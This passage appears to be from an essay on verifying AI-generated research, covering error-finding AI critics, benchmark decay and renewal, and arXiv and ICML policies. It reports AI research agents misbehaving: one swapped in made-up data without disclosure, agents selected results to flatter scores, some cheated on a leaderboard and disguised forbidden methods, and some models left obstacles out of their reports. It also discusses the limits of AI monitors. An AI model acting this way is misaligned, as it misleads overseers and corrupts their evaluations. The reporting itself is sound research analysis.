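US federal agencies already use parts of this procedure when they choose which research to fund. The blogger elmerdata, who has studied these agencies, explains in *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?* that they don't assume reviewers will be unbiased or correct. They publish their criteria, disclose conflicts of interest, keep written records and leave the final decision to officials who are accountable for it.

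Telling a reviewer to look for errors helps. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports a test of two older models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2 percent with one that told them to verify the work. Even the higher rate is poor, so it matters what else a critic has to work with.

### Access to code and logs

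The best evidence on access comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, on a task they had invented so that no model could have seen it before. The systems had to develop a method for deciding whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues looked for four faults:

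- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** Each system picked four of 20 datasets without being told how hard they were. When The AI Scientist could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18 percent when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list.
- **Leaking test data into training.** The team mislabelled 20 or 30 percent of the test examples, so an honest method could score only about 80 or 70 percent. Neither system trained on the test data. However, four of The AI Scientist's 20 runs scored above 97 percent, because the system had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Its papers didn't always disclose this.
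- **Misusing metrics.** The systems could report either or both of two equally valid measures that gave different results. Neither system systematically chose the more flattering one, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.
- **Selecting results afterwards.** Each system picked the best of five experiments. The team then swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist picked that experiment in 49 percent of trials, having never picked it before the swap. Agent Laboratory picked it in 10 percent, up from 1 percent.

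Both Mo and the study's conclusion list all four faults as findings. The experiments support this for selecting results and, in one system, for choosing easy benchmarks, but not for leakage or deliberate misuse of metrics. The undisclosed dataset changes are arguably as serious as either of those.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a critic could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had it, and planted the fault by hand when it was rare. They asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which projects had the fault. Guessing would be right half the time.

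| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selected results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did no better than guessing. A stronger model might notice more hints, but if a paper doesn't mention the 39 variants the agent discarded, even an excellent critic has little evidence to work with. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-produced paper.

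Even with full access, the model wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects, while catching 78 percent of the faulty ones. At those rates, if one paper in ten had a particular fault, the model would correctly flag 78 out of 1,000 papers and wrongly flag 270. Most of the flagged papers would be sound, so a venue that used such a critic would need to let authors reply and have someone else decide.

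The model also had an easier job than most critics because its instructions described the fault to look for. Logs help only if they are complete. OpenAI's newest models more often leave out known obstacles when they report their work, so it is safer for software to record the runs automatically, as Mo proposes.

### How many errors AI critics find

In a 2025 test, AI critics missed most of the serious errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, called SPOT, which uses 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted and that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of the errors. Only 6.1 percent of the errors it reported were among the 91, so a person checking its reports would have followed about 15 false leads for each real error.

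The *FLAWS* benchmark (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses planted errors instead. Language models altered papers from the machine-learning conference ICML so that a key claim no longer held, producing 713 test cases. The best model, GPT-5, listed ten suspicious passages per paper, and the list included the error 39.1 percent of the time. The top three passages included it only 19.2 percent of the time.

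Results from 2026 are much better, though they come from different tests. The open-source tool OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The tool caught 71.6 percent of them when it ran on GPT-5.5, compared with 59.8 percent when the same model read the whole paper in response to a single prompt.

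Google's Paper Assistant Tool has the highest score, though only on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) uses only the mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs, which contain 29 such errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them with a single prompt. The tool found 26 using the same model, by dividing each paper into segments and spending more computation on the difficult ones.

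That is 89.7 percent, which is not directly comparable with the earlier 21 percent. The selection left out duplicated figures, of which o3 had found none, and the new grading accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. o3 had already found 62.6 percent of the errors in equations and proofs when it had four attempts.

Testing older and newer models on the same errors is a fairer way to measure progress. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Paul Litvak altered or deleted text in ten psychology papers to create 100 errors. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them at its best and the older GPT-5.4 caught 60. But Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59. Gaps of a few errors mean little in a test this small, but a conference can't assume that the latest model is the best critic.

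Together, the systems Litvak tested caught all but seven of the errors, 93 in total, and the seven they missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the details of preregistration (a research plan that scientists file before collecting data) and the statement that the paper reported every measure. A careful reviewer would have asked whether any measures went unreported. Omissions like this make access to logs more important, since logs can show what a paper leaves out.

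There is also some evidence from unaltered papers, because two conferences let authors run Google's tool on their work before submitting it. At ICML, 35 percent of the 733 authors who answered a survey said the tool had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and 31 percent ran new experiments as a result. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 12 percent of 124 respondents reported such a gap. Vijay Vazirani, a STOC author, said the tool had found a fatal bug in an algorithm in time to fix it.

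The tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers for the two conferences, so the survey covers a minority of them, and authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer. Even so, these reports show that AI critics can find real errors that experts have missed in their own work. The authors also had good reason to act on the criticism, because they could still fix their papers privately.

### Criticism that doesn't change the paper

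AI agents don't always make good use of criticism. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) ran the six-day study in which experts rejected both of an agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Each expert had spent months on the question the agent was working on and had written an unpublished paper about it, so the agent couldn't look up their answers.

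Kirgis and colleagues chose these judges because ordinary conference review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in.

Before the experts saw its work, the agent went through dozens of rounds of revision, with reviews from another agent and from outside tools, as its instructions required. Its own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the problems that the experts later pointed out, such as small or artificial datasets, but the agent responded by adding caveats to its findings and kept the same research design. It left more than half of its $3,000 budget for model use unspent. When the team repeated one of the projects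 with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the same failings appeared.

The critics in this study raised the objections they should have, but the agent decided for itself how to respond. A separate judge could have refused to accept the paper until the agent ran a better experiment. A caveat can be the right response when a result is sound but narrower than the author first claimed. The judge has to decide whether the response repairs the claim or leaves too little of it for the paper to be worth publishing.

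The study covers only two questions, and the experts knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. But they complained about basic problems, such as conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and the AI reviewers had made many of the same points.

### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof still needs a judge. Software verifies every step, but it checks the statement that somebody encoded, which may differ from what the paper says in prose. If the two differ, a correct proof can leave the paper's claim unproven.

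*The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of formal proof. In this field, "consensus" is how several computers with copies of the same data agree on the order in which to carry out commands. The team built a system in which AI agents designed a new consensus protocol and proved in Lean that it was safe, meaning roughly that the copies behave like a single machine and never contradict each other. This took about 24 hours and cost around $200.

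The team also used agents to formalise existing protocols in Lean, which exposed four previously unreported safety flaws. Trying to write a proof can reveal a case that the designers overlooked, because a proof has to cover every order in which messages can arrive and machines can fail, while tests cover only some of them.

However, the proofs apply to a model of each protocol, and the program that runs on real computers may not match the model. The proofs also cover only safety, not whether users eventually get an answer, so a protocol that never answered anyone could still be proved safe. This danger is realistic, because a general-purpose coding agent the team tried first wrote several versions that stopped serving users even though most of the computers were still running.

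Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper, and Burgelin and colleagues conclude that this kind of work still needs human experts. Even their field's standard definition of correct behaviour had needed a correction, which they adopted. In much of AI research, it is harder to know what to encode. For example, the claim that a training method makes models more honest has no agreed formal version that software could check.

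### Where to publish criticism

A position paper from NeurIPS 2025 argues that the major machine-learning conferences have no credible, highly visible venue for rigorous critiques and corrections of earlier work, and that conferences should open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. It was one of three position papers discussed on a panel that NeurIPS describes in *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*.

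A conference track for refutations could let critics earn a publication for work that now brings them little credit, but a panel discussion doesn't commit any conference to opening one. The track would also need its own reviewers, since refutations can be wrong, and those reviewers would need the original code and logs to settle many disputes. Critics would probably concentrate on famous papers, where a refutation attracts the most attention. That would leave most papers unchecked, though errors in famous papers tend to mislead more people.

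Ma's blueprints, which chart how a paper's claims depend on its evidence, would let critics attach objections to the paper itself. Each claim has its own box in the chart, and a critic can attach another box to it, called a "risk". The author then answers the objection or changes the claim's status. Suppose a paper claims that a safety test works in every language, but the only evidence linked to that claim comes from English. A critic could attach a risk to that claim, and later readers would see at once whether the author had answered it.

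Software can help with some of this, such as flagging claims that the author has marked as supported without linking any support, but it can't tell whether the evidence is any good. Ma acknowledges that an author could generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, or hide the hardest part of an argument inside one large box. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers find more errors with a blueprint than with an ordinary paper. A blueprint also can't replace the logs, because it contains only what the author chose to include.

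### Scarce critics and cheap objections

Expert critics are scarce. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because grading each one took an expert days. If an expert spent two days on each of the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026, reviewing that month's submissions would take about 4,000 people working full time. According to elmerdata, Mo proposes varying the amount of checking. Software would run routine checks on everything, people would inspect random samples and flagged cases, and only high-stakes claims would get a comprehensive review.

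Objections are now very easy to produce, and many are wrong or trivial. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models checked published articles from eight journals for clear errors. They reported such errors in most of the articles, and the number depended much more on the model than on the journal. A spot check found that some of the supposed errors weren't errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

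Better systems have the same problem to a lesser degree. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on weak papers, but still made 16 on papers that were highly cited, highly rated or singled out by a conference. About 41 percent of public users' votes on its comments were negative, mostly because the comments were wrong or petty. Google's tool sometimes marked valid proofs as incorrect, and 44 percent of the STOC respondents did not describe its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

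Paying critics could make this worse. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 produced 512 comments on ten papers for about $3, or roughly half a cent each. Suppose a conference paid $100 for every objection that its judge upheld. Someone could profit by submitting 10,000 machine-written objections even if only one succeeded, and the judge would have to read all 10,000.

A deposit would discourage this. Let W be the reward for an objection that the judge upholds, d the deposit that the critic loses if the judge rejects it, and p the probability of success. If writing the objection costs almost nothing, it is worth submitting when

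p·W > (1 − p)·d, or p > d/(W + d).

With a reward of $100 and a deposit of $25, critics gain on average only from objections with more than a 20 percent chance of success. If they estimate their chances correctly, the judge will reject fewer than four objections for each one that succeeds. A larger deposit would reduce the judge's work further but deter critics who have little money or who have found a real error that is hard to explain.

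The reward should also depend on how seriously the error affects the paper. If a wrong sign in a footnote earned as much as data leakage that invalidates the main result, critics would look for wrong signs, which are easier to find. The judge would therefore have to decide both whether each error is real and how much it matters, which takes more expertise than confirming a typo.

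## Whether benchmarks built ahead of need stay useful

Judges who rule on objections one at a time can handle only a limited number of papers. With a shared benchmark, people do much of this work in advance by agreeing on the tasks and the scoring rule, and a program can then score thousands of attempts. Benchmarks are therefore an obvious thing to build before more capable agents arrive, provided they will still be useful by then.

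A benchmark consists of test items, a scoring rule, a record format and an organisation that renews it, and these parts age at different speeds. Similarly, school exam questions lose their value once pupils have seen them, but the exam board that writes each year's paper can go on for decades.

### How quickly test items wear out

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that experts wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, stayed useful for little more than a year. At its launch in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems, because Epoch had by then dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.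 But errors explain little of the rise. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, dropping them would have raised a score of 5 percent to only about 9 percent.

SWE-bench Verified gives an AI system a bug report from a real software project and runs hidden tests on the system's fix. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, as Ganhotra recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). One reason was that answers had appeared in models' training data. According to the blog post *BYOB*, three leading models could reproduce original fixes, down to the code comments, when OpenAI gave them only a task's ID and a brief hint.

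The other reason was faulty tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that at least 59.4 percent of tasks were flawed, but that figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

Faulty tasks distort a benchmark more as models improve. Suppose no model can pass those 82 tasks. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 291 tasks, and 28 percent of those failures come from faulty tasks. For a model that solves 90 percent of the sound tasks, the share is about two thirds, so most of the tasks that seem hardest may be faulty.

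OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In OpenAI's audit, AI agents and a human researcher judged 200 of the tasks faulty, while five experienced developers counted 249. In one task, the description specified a single space, but the hidden test required two. To score 80.3 percent, the best system must have passed at least 56 of the 200 faulty tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some of the faulty tasks had tests that were too lenient, which would explain some of those passes.

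Copying may also explain part of models' scores on SWE-bench Pro. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the test in June after finding that some models copied the correct solution from the project's own history. OpenAI, which criticized the test later, had an interest in discrediting it, since its GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on it in Artificial Analysis's index, against 64 to 84 on other tests. But Artificial Analysis's earlier decision makes OpenAI's criticism easier to believe.

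These cases are not unusual. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, meaning that their scores no longer reliably separated the leading models. For a benchmark with n items, where s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best, they calculate

S = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)²/SE²), with SE² = (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n.

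SE estimates how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance. S is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to SE. With 500 items and scores of 80 and 75 percent, S is 0.85, which the paper classes as high saturation.

The usual formula for chance variation divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues used √n so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. With n, the same scores give an S of 0.03, which counts as low. Only 18 percent of the benchmarks stay in the same category under both versions, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changes. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore safer than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated. Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks curated by experts held up better, and that keeping the test data private made no clear difference. The evidence on privacy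 is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

### What was left after the items

When Epoch corrected Tier 4 and later declared it saturated, readers learned which scores they could still trust. Epoch still has its contacts among mathematicians and its experience of finding errors, which it can use to make another set of problems. The old problems can at least show whether a new model has become worse at mathematics.

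SWE-bench Pro uses the same scoring method as SWE-bench Verified, so the method has outlasted its first set of items, but it has not become more reliable. Both benchmarks use tests from the history of real projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular change. Such tests can reject a correct fix that takes a different form.

Artificial Analysis's index also stayed in use, because the firm could replace one test and keep the rest. When a newer test replaced SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's coding agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Anyone comparing scores from before and after June has to account for the switch.

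Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would make this kind of information compulsory. Each leaderboard would publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on the tasks that passed the audit. This rule can be adopted before anyone knows what the next benchmark will contain.

### Designs meant to last

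Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, believes they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). One proposed fix, from SWE-bench creator Ofir Press and relayed in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), is to make questions so hard that models three times as good as today's would still score zero.

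A test too hard for every current system might last longer, but for its first years nobody could use it to compare models. It would also be hard to tell its difficult questions from its broken ones, since every system would fail both. The errors in FrontierMath suggest that even tests written by experts contain many mistakes.

PeerBench replaces the questions continually instead. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, compare it to a supervised exam. A contributor writes a secret test and a program to score it, and registers a cryptographic fingerprint of both so people can later confirm that nobody altered them. The contributor runs the test once on every registered model. At least three randomly chosen reviewers see parts of the test and rate its quality, which affects how much it counts. The test stays in a pool until newer ones displace it, then the platform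 publishes the questions, answers, logs and reviews. Published tests no longer affect scores, but anyone can practise on them or look for faults in them.

Renewing the test questions makes models harder to compare. If PeerBench tests each model on arrival, models released months apart get different questions. Testing all models on the same day makes the comparison fair, but developers have to wait and contributors must supply a new test for the next round. Wohnig and colleagues want to offer both options, and their prototype favours immediate testing.

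The prototype is also less secure than the plan. The plan calls for models to run in a sealed environment, but the prototype sends questions to an interface that the model's developer provides, so the developer could keep them and train its next model on them. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and expect a new model's score to become fair once the tests that predate it have been retired.

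A second weakness is that reviewers have a reason to copy, because they gain reputation when their ratings match the consensus and they can see each other's reviews. Hiding the reviews until everyone has submitted, as Zong and Zhang propose for their record of checks, would be an easy improvement.

Record formats don't need replacing as often. LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, has two published scores on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, because two teams ran the test with different software. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format that would make the reason for such a difference visible. Each record lists who ran the evaluation, the model, the settings, and how to read the score. It can also include the model's answer to every question. By May 2026, the public repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

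Most of those records are incomplete, and 98 percent of them lack the name of the service or software that ran the model. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some of the models may no longer be available. Mo gives the same reason for logging agents' experiments from the start.

Batzner and colleagues expect the format to change, so later versions can add fields, for example for new kinds of agents. Older records stay valid under the version their contributors used. The community discusses any proposed major change, and the maintainers then decide by consensus or, failing that, by a majority with the dissent on record. A correction is a new record linked to the old one, and a retraction adds a flag and a reason, but nobody edits the accepted record itself. Contributors and users have had no disputes over data so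 far, so the procedure for errors is untested.

### Who pays for renewal

Hard questions cost money every year. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how useful a test item is for telling leading models apart:

d = φ(θ − c)·(1 − z).

θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the leading models. φ is largest when θ equals c. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers have been able to prepare for the item. As c rises, old items become too easy, and replacements have to come from a shrinking group of experts. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty. Their evidence that such experts are scarce comes from micro1, which sells expert labour and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

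Esposito and Zhang then argue that private producers will spend too little on benchmarks, because most of the benefit goes to others. If a benchmark's value to society grows with the square root of the money spent on it, and its producer captures half of that value, the producer does best by spending a quarter of what would be best for society. Esposito and Zhang want public or quasi-public funding for pools of secret test items, with open procedures and independent governance.

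Private funding can also compromise a benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and that neither OpenAI nor Epoch disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's FrontierMath score. OpenAI and Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had no way to check.

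The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models largely drafted, also calls for continuous evaluation outside the AI companies, funded by government and philanthropy. Wohnig and colleagues suggest the US standards agency NIST or the industry consortium MLCommons as hosts, and would combine public funding with submission fees. Setting up a host takes time, but can begin before anyone knows which questions it will need in three years.

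### A target for automated researchers

The best reason to build benchmarks early is that they could direct automated research once it arrives. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* makes this argument about alignment. If automated researchers become much faster than people, they may redo a year of today's work on alignment methods in a day. But they will need measures of progress, and deciding how to measure honesty, for example, may be hard to automate. Today's researchers could therefore contribute more by working on the measures. The post recommends a process that keeps producing new benchmarks, on the grounds that a fixed one probably would not work for all future systems.

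In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures of kinds that already had public benchmarks, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model.

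An agent first proposed a training method in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the result. Once an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It then posted its result to a forum and leaderboard shared by all five agents, so the others could build on its code.

A separate evaluator scored the trained models on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40 percent. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions,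 and nobody told them about a further, held-out benchmark.

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The team also tested one leading method per failure with Petri, an automated tool that stages adversarial conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and these methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison. The gains on the held-out benchmark carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

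The shared forum seems to have helped. Agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3 percent of the gap with it and 17.1 percent without it, though the team ran each version only once.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting GPUs, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

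The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The agents could try repeatedly, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 methods, and even if all of them were equally good, the highest score would typically be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, but they found that agents who started from a human idea performed no better than agents who chose their own direction.

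The qualification "well-characterized" in the paper's title is important because people had already named these failures, described them and built ways to measure them. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents would have had no score to improve for a failure that nobody had noticed yet. The same is true of safety questions where people can't agree on what success looks like.

The study supports building benchmarks early, since automated researchers could use ones that people had made for other purposes. But the team had to validate each benchmark before using it, and the models it trained in the main experiments were small. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The team replaced the public benchmarks with Petri for this experiment because frontier models now act as agents and their behaviour matters more. The best result scored 65 percent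 on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Petri was both the target and the test, so this result is less convincing than the ones with held-out data.

### When the measure becomes the target

The main objection to building benchmarks early is that people and agents can raise a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Branford and Kraft cite Meta's Llama 4, whose team used different versions of the model for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The measure may also be poor from the start. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half either didn't define what they measured or used a contested definition. An early benchmark with a bad definition of honesty could lead thousands of agents to work toward the wrong goal.

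Chen and colleagues found that their agents cheated to raise the score in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. In the others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden method. None of these attempts produced a method that the paper reports. The true number may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases. A model may fail to recognize its own cheating. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

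Benchmarks can also mislead when agents optimise for them honestly. When agents worked on a single benchmark, their gains didn't generalise. With several benchmarks, Petri results improved as the scores rose, so the benchmarks tracked the real aim reasonably well. But when the team required agents to propose unusual methods for sycophancy, the winning method did at least as well on the benchmarks and worse on Petri, so it would have looked like a success on the benchmarks alone.

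Anyone who uses benchmarks as targets needs at least one good measure that nobody has optimised, and such measures don't stay that way for long. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which methods to test with Petri, so it could no longer serve as the final test of those methods. In the Opus experiment, Petri also became the target. A team that repeats this work every few months will need a steady supply of new tests. That is a better reason to fund an organisation that can make them than to stockpile questions now.

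## Whether rules made early work better than rules made late

A venue can adopt a rule much faster than it can set up an organisation that writes new tests every year. arXiv acted late, introducing four rules between October 2025 and October 2026, when AI writing was already common. It restricted review papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, announced a one-year ban for authors who post unchecked AI text, and limited everyone to two submissions a month. The machine-learning conference ICML settled its 2026 rules on AI in reviewing before reviewing began, and then enforced them.

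### The restriction on review papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Review articles summarise earlier research, and position papers argue for an opinion. Authors must now supply proof of acceptance. arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and The Decoder reports that it complained many were little more than annotated bibliographies. According to 404 Media, arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of old rules.

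arXiv attributed much of the flood to AI but gave no figures on how much of it AI had written. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, tested the claim. They had a language model sort computer science papers into review papers (including position papers) and others, and ran a sample of the titles and abstracts through Pangram, the detector that *Organization Science* used. In 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3 percent of the review papers and 23.3 percent of the others, so arXiv was right that AI text was more common in review papers.

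But authors posted only about 12,000 review papers that year, compared with 141,000 others. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that AI generated 4,783 of the review papers and 26,801 of the others, almost six times as many. (Their percentages and totals imply about 5,200 and 32,900, a similar ratio.) When they checked full texts, both percentages fell by about half, but the percentage for review papers was still higher.

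They conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time, since keeping out every review paper would shrink the category by only 8 percent. But the rule is fairly well targeted. Pangram would flag about 43 of every 100 review papers the rule blocks, and arXiv could hardly stop accepting ordinary research papers.

The rule also affects some fields much more than others. Review and position papers make up 49 percent of the Computers and Society section but only 2 percent of Computer Vision. Elazar and Antoniak warn that Computers and Society could lose half its papers. Half is the most it could lose, because authors can still post papers that a journal or conference has accepted.

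Elazar and Antoniak could not measure the moderators' full workload because arXiv did not give them data on rejected papers. They could count only papers that appeared on the site. If moderators had already been rejecting many AI-written reviews, those reviews took up more of their time than the posted papers suggest. The data also end in mid-December 2025, too early to show what the rule achieved.

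The study allows a rough guess at what would have happened if arXiv had acted earlier. Pangram flagged only 7.4 percent of review papers in 2023, so the same rule would have blocked about 12 unflagged papers for every flagged one that year, compared with 1.3 in 2025. An early rule would mostly have burdened people who wrote their own abstracts.

The late rule may not stay well targeted either. Review papers were 2.7 times as likely as other papers to be flagged in 2023, but only 1.9 times as likely by 2025. As agents get better at running experiments, ordinary research papers will become easier to generate too, and there will be less reason to single out reviews.

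### The one-year ban and the monthly cap

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich announced that arXiv would penalize authors who don't check what AI has written for them. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's comments left in the text. A moderator flags the paper, and a section chair has to confirm the evidence. One offence is enough for a one-year ban, though authors can appeal. Maruccia (2026) reports that after the ban, they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Dietterich reasons that every author takes responsibility for a paper's entire contents, and that such obvious mistakes cast doubt on the rest of it.

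This standard of evidence protects innocent authors, but it catches only those who are careless. Someone can still submit a worthless paper after deleting the chatbot's comments and checking that the references exist, and an agent can do that cleanup in minutes. arXiv does not seem to have published the number of bans, and there is no public evidence that the rule has made papers more reliable.

The monthly cap, which began on 1 October 2026, deals with quantity. The Insider explains how arXiv counts:

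- Each person may submit two papers per calendar month, in any category.
- Rejected papers count, because moderators have to read those as well.
- A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it.
- Papers still under moderation from the previous month don't reduce the new month's allowance.

An older rule, in force since 2024, also bars anyone from having more than three papers under moderation at once. It came before most of the recent surge but was a weak restraint on prolific authors. If moderators cleared each paper in two days, an author who always had three under moderation could submit 45 a month.

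Gault reports that arXiv's moderators used to decide for themselves when to limit an author. They limited anyone who submitted far more papers than a person could plausibly write, but Boboris explains that AI has made it unclear what a reasonable number is. arXiv also complains of more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more studies that authors have split into several papers.

A fixed number is easier to apply consistently than a moderator's judgment, but it restricts productive authors who have never caused trouble. Gooding (2026) notes that researchers have debated whether the limit should apply to everyone. A rule aimed only at the few authors whom Dietterich blames might seem fairer, but moderators would first have to read enough of their papers to identify them.

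The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap by taking turns to submit. Ten co-authors could upload 20 papers a month between them. About 20,200 people submitting two papers each could have reached even the record total for September 2026 without exceeding the cap. The cap limits how much of the moderators' time one person can use, but not the total. The cap also depends on each person having only one account. The endorsement rule from January 2026 may help, since a new author could previously qualify with just an academic email address.

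Nobody seems to have published measurements of the cap's effects. A fall in submissions would show little, because a cap prevents some submissions regardless of quality. The time sound papers wait for approval would be a more useful measure, since Dietterich says the flood of submissions has delayed some of them by days or weeks.

### Two reviewing policies at ICML

In November 2025, ICML's organisers asked past reviewers whether the conference should allow AI in reviewing, as the machine-learning researcher Benjamin Recht (2026) describes in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. The organisers sent their final survey to a random sample of 500 people and received 74 answers. Opinion was divided, so they adopted both of the policies they had proposed. Policy A prohibited any use of language models for reviewing. Policy B let reviewers give a paper to a model that protected its confidentiality,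 but they had to assess the paper and write the review themselves.

Reviewers chose one of the policies, and the organisers assigned one to those who said they had no preference. The organisers later flagged about 800 reviews, or 1 percent of the total, as violations of Policy A, and checked each by hand. They then rejected all 497 papers that the offending reviewers had co-authored.

The organisers defended this as a response to broken agreements. As the field changes, they wrote, "the thing we must protect most actively is our trust in each other". They also said conferences have to adapt their rules and discipline people who break them.

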